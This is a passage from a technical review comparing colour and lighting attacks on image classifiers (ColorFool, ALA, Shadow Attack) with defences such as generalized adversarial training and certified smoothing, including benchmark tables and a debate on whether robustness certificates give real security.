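Generalized adversarial training (GAT) has no comparable published figures beyond the ±0.2 range used in its training. For brightness, a classifier's owner could fill this gap by testing every distinct version of each photograph, since a range of ±0.5 produces only 255 of them.

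### Recolouring by region

A hue shift that turns a red wall green also turns faces green, which limits how far an attacker can go before the picture looks wrong. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, avoid this by recolouring different parts of a photograph separately. They use Lab, a colour system with one component for lightness and two for colour. The attack has three steps:

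1. A segmentation network finds people, sky, vegetation and water, because viewers would quickly notice odd colours there.
2. The program leaves people unchanged and draws random colour shifts for sky, vegetation and water from ranges that look natural. The rest of the picture can take any colour.
3. If the classifier still gives the original label, the program tries again with larger shifts. Lightness stays the same throughout, which preserves the shapes of objects.

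The attack needs only the classifier's answers, not its weights. The table shows how often it changed the label that three versions of a ResNet-110 gave to a CIFAR-10 image. Prototype conformity loss is a training method that pushes apart a network's internal representations of different classes.

| Training | ℓ∞ pixel attack | 2018 hue and saturation attack | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 86.7 | 99.4 |
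| Prototype conformity loss | 56.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ℓ∞ adversarial training | 50.0 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The two defences together nearly halve the success of the pixel attack, but they give no protection against ColorFool and make the network more vulnerable to the 2018 attack. However, both defences were designed for pixel changes. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test a network trained on colour attacks, and GAT did not exist yet.

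The rule about natural colours hardly affects these results, probably because images of 32 × 32 pixels contain little detail for a segmentation network to use. Without the rule, ColorFool succeeded on 99.8% of images against the most heavily defended network. On ImageNet, where the images have more detail, the rule lowered the success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 from 94.8% to 91.7%.

To check that the pictures still looked good, the researchers used a network that predicts how people rate photographs. It gave ColorFool's ImageNet pictures an average score of 5.24 and the originals 5.23. The score measures appearance and does not show whether people could still name the object.

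### Relighting by tone

By contrast, the adversarial lightness attack in *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) changes lightness and leaves the two colour components alone. It uses a tone curve, which maps each lightness value to a new one. The curve has 64 straight pieces, and a gradient search adjusts their slopes over 100 steps.

A tone curve with four equal pieces can reverse the order of two tones, which changes of brightness, contrast and gamma never do. If the slopes are 2, 1, −1 and 2, a tone at 0.5 moves up to 0.75 and a tone at 0.75 moves down to 0.5, so a pale wall becomes darker than the mid-grey cup in front of it. Certificates for brightness, contrast and gamma therefore do not cover the resulting picture.

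Reversing tones makes the attack stronger. When its curves had to preserve the order of tones, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 84.3% of ImageNet photographs. Removing that rule raised the rate to 94.2%, and random starting slopes raised it to 99.0%, but the pictures looked unnatural. The final version keeps lightness within the original photograph's range and penalises flat pieces of the curve, which would merge different tones into one. It fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs and three other networks on 96.2% to 99.1%.

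All four networks were trained in the ordinary way, so these results do not show how well any defence would work. Training on ReColorAdv might help, since that attack also remaps individual tones, but ReColorAdv allows only small changes in lightness. Checking every possible curve is not feasible, because even if each of the 64 pieces could have only two slopes, there would be 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, curves.

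### Pixel noise on top of a lighting change

A brightness certificate gives no protection against pixel noise, because it depends only on how the network classifies lighter and darker versions of one picture. Suppose the two pixels in the top left corner of a photograph have the same value, and a network classifies the image as "frog" when those pixels match and "ship" when they differ. A brightness shift without clipping changes both pixels equally, so every randomly shifted copy is classified as "frog" and the photograph receives the widest possible certificate. Raising one of the two pixels by one level then changes the classification of every copy to "ship".

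No real network is this simple, but the undefended CIFAR-10 network that withstood most brightness shifts also failed completely against small pixel changes.

A certificate that covers both brightness and pixel changes requires random pixel noise as well as random brightness. Li and colleagues certified classifiers against rotation, brightness and a small ℓ2 change together, to allow for an attacker who makes the intended change imprecisely. For rotation, they already test many angles and certify a small ℓ2 ball around each rotated picture. If every picture in the range is within ℓ2 distance M of a tested one, balls of radius M + 0.05 also cover any extra pixel change of ℓ2 size up to 0.05.

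On ImageNet, allowing the extra pixel change lowered certified accuracy from 26.8% to 26.6%, or by one photograph in 500. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10° and brightness shifts of up to 10%, certified accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.2%. The drop was probably larger on CIFAR-10 because the rotation models used weaker pixel noise. Its standard deviation was 0.05, so an extra pixel change of 0.05 is a full standard deviation. The ImageNet model's noise was ten times as strong.

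An ℓ2 change of 0.05 is only enough to move 162 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph by one brightness level each. GAT's pixel attack can move all of them by four levels, an ℓ2 change of about 6.1. The next table shows the TSS result beside the strongest attack that Hsiung and colleagues ran against GAT on ImageNet.

| | TSS | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±30° | ±10° |
| Brightness | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
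| Contrast and saturation | Unchanged | ±30% each |
| Hue | Unchanged | Whole colour wheel |
| Pixel changes | ℓ2 up to 0.05 | ℓ∞ up to 4/255 |
| Certified accuracy | 26.6 | None reported |
| Accuracy under attack | 36.4 | 11.8 |
| Undefended network, same attack | 14.0 | 0.0 |

The two defences cannot be ranked from these figures because they were tested against different attacks. TSS faces larger rotations, but GAT faces far larger pixel changes and three more kinds of colour change, and the last row suggests that GAT's test is harder overall. GAT's 11.8% is low, but it is higher than the 2.8% of the ℓ∞-trained network it started from.

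### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Many image changes that a deployed classifier encounters are accidental. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C imitate them by applying automatic corruptions, such as fog, frost and blur, to the standard test images. Li and colleagues tested 19 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, with 500 images for each. They used the TSS models built for blur, translation, brightness and contrast. These models had been trained on four of the 19 corruptions (brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise). They were again compared with undefended networks and AugMix.

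| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: undefended | AugMix | TSS | ImageNet-C: undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 82.4 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 |
| Contrast | 23.8 | 26.0 | 49.8 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Saturation | 79.6 | 83.4 | 63.6 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 25.8 |
| Fog | 63.4 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 34.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 33.0 |
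| Pixelation | 42.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 19.6 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

TSS slightly outperforms AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, doing better on ten corruptions and worse on nine, but AugMix is clearly better on average on ImageNet-C. TSS does especially well on blur and pixelation, which both remove fine detail, so training with blur seems to help against similar corruptions too.

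In the brightness row, TSS does worse than a network with no defence, which is surprising because it was trained on brightness changes. Li and colleagues looked at the corrupted pictures and suggest that some are too severely altered even for people to recognise. This can't be the whole explanation, since the undefended network correctly classifies 82.4% of the same kind of picture on CIFAR-10-C.

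The four-change TSS model's lower accuracy on ordinary images explains most of the gap between it and the undefended network on CIFAR-10-C. It classifies 77.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 88.6% for the undefended network, and each keeps about 93% of its clean accuracy under the brightness corruption. On ImageNet-C, however, TSS keeps only 58% of its clean accuracy, while the undefended network keeps 76%. Clipping may contribute to this difference, because it has removed detail from the bright areas of the stored corrupted images, and TSS's transformations do not include it.

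Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 6,000 images generated by ALA, mixed with ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on lightness-corrupted ImageNet-C images rose modestly, from 58.9% to 62.0%. They did not report whether the network also became harder to fool with ALA itself.

None of these scores describes an attacker, who would choose the worst change for each picture.

### Tests under real lights

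Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce their attack with lamps. They photographed each object, computed an adversarial picture with a simpler 16-piece curve, arranged the lighting to resemble it, and took a second photograph from the same position. The second photographs fooled a ResNet-50 on 80% of 50 objects. They don't report a comparison with random lighting changes, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from matching the computed picture.

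Even unplanned lighting can sharply reduce a model's performance. In simulated tests by Watanabe and colleagues, a robot-control model completed 81.2% of one set of tasks under normal light, 15.4% under a randomly placed spotlight and 0.0% under an optimised one. The random spotlight caused about four-fifths of the drop that the optimised one did. The model controls a robot arm instead of classifying images, but the result shows how much damage can come from local lighting, which no single brightness setting can describe.

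Researchers have fooled vision systems with projectors, lasers, shadows and reflected light, according to a review in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026). It also notes that lighting tests of vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, have mostly used digitally altered images. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) reports that earlier lighting attacks focused on a few applications, such as traffic signs, and usually optimised only one light source, whereas its own attack adjusts several at once.

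Classifiers can be tested without an attacker on real photographs taken by day and by night. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such a test with German traffic signs. The method first learns from dark and bright photographs to turn a dark picture of a sign into a realistic daylight one, then uses this variation in training. Classifiers trained this way did 10 to 20% better than the comparison classifiers, which reached about 50% accuracy.

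None of these studies tests GAT or TSS, so there is still no direct evidence of how well either defence works when a lamp lights only part of a scene.

### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate proves only that a label stays the same, so a model can certify a wrong label. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, which researchers can identify because they know what their test images show. The correct labels are not known for the images a model classifies after deployment.

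*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can make a model give a picture a wrong label with a large certificate. An ordinary attack stops just after the picture crosses into a wrong class, where the vote among the picture's random copies is close and any certificate is small. The paper's Shadow Attack changes the picture further, until the model gives nearly all of the copies the same wrong label. This takes a large pixel change, so the attack favours smooth changes that preserve the colour balance by altering red, green and blue by similar amounts. The result looks like faint, uneven shading.

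Ghiasi and colleagues attacked classifiers smoothed with pixel noise. The less restricted version of their attack found a misclassified picture for every CIFAR-10 image on which the model gave an answer. At a noise level of 0.5, the wrong labels had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched images. Adversarial training of the smoothed model raised the average for untouched images to 0.60, but the average for attacked images was still 0.65.

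The paper describes the false certificates as larger on average than the genuine ones, which is true at every noise level on CIFAR-10 but only at the lowest on ImageNet. At a noise level of 0.5 on ImageNet, the certificates averaged 0.38 for attacked photographs and 0.61 for untouched ones. To save computation, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have produced larger false certificates.

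Certificates based on bounds have the same weakness. On nine small CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 33% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28% of untouched images received one for the right label.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates remain mathematically valid under the attack. If the original picture has a certificate of radius r for "frog" and the altered one has a certificate of radius s for "ship", the two certified balls cannot overlap, because the classifier gives each picture only one label. The pictures must therefore be at least r + s apart. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, the radii are 0.13 and 0.24, so the attacker changed the picture by at least 0.37, well outside the first certified ball.

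The same argument applies beyond pixel noise. An attacker could add shading to a photograph of a frog until a brightness-smoothed model classifies it as a ship at almost every brightness level. The model would then produce a valid certificate for "ship" against brightness shifts.

### Whether certificates improve security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates, as researchers now present them, may give "more security theater than actual security". A certificate measures the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, but users may read it as evidence that nobody has tampered with the picture, and drop other precautions. To show how little a certificate can mean, they imagine a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label with 75% of the vote, so that every picture gets a certificate.

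That example is an objection to certificates issued for individual images in deployment, but not to certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%, the same as its clean accuracy, and anyone who saw that figure would reject the classifier.

A certificate for a photograph that may already have been altered can still rule out some attacks. Suppose a model receives a photograph and certifies its label for brightness shifts of up to 0.4. If an attacker made that photograph by shifting the brightness of another by 0.3, without clipping, the original lies within the certified range and the model must give it the same label. The shift alone therefore cannot have turned a correctly classified photograph into a misclassified one. The certificate does not cover any other changes the attacker may have made.

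Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region where a certificate rules out misclassified pictures. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an attack that used this information produced the smallest pixel changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This leak matters less for brightness alone, since an attacker who can query the model can try all 205 pictures in a range of ±0.4.

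*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification is worthwhile because proofs end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it with a better attack. It regards robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. On this view, a brightness certificate is useful even though the classifier could still fail under attacks the certificate doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues accept a similar argument, that partial protection is better than none, but think that calling such protection a guarantee will lead people to neglect what it leaves unprotected.

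The usefulness of a certificate therefore depends on whether something else limits the attacker to the certified changes. A photo-sharing service that lets users adjust only the brightness of pictures it already holds could enforce the range, so a proof that includes clipping would protect it. A service that accepts any uploaded file cannot enforce the range, because a user can add pixel noise before uploading.

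Broad adversarial training has the stronger case when an attacker can choose among many kinds of change. GAT trains on six kinds, which leaves an attacker fewer easy alternatives, while a certificate for brightness and contrast would not cover most of them. GAT also needs only one network run per picture.

Cullen and colleagues object that defences without proofs are usually responses to particular attacks, and that an attacker needs only one opening that the defender missed. GAT is open to this objection, since nobody appears to have tested it against ColorFool, ALA or a real spotlight. The ColorFool results give reason for caution, because prototype conformity loss and ℓ∞ adversarial training together nearly halved the success of an ℓ∞ pixel attack but gave no protection against ColorFool. A brightness certificate does not cover these attacks either, but the owner knows exactly which changes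 it does cover, whereas the limits of adversarial training are discovered only when someone tries a new attack.
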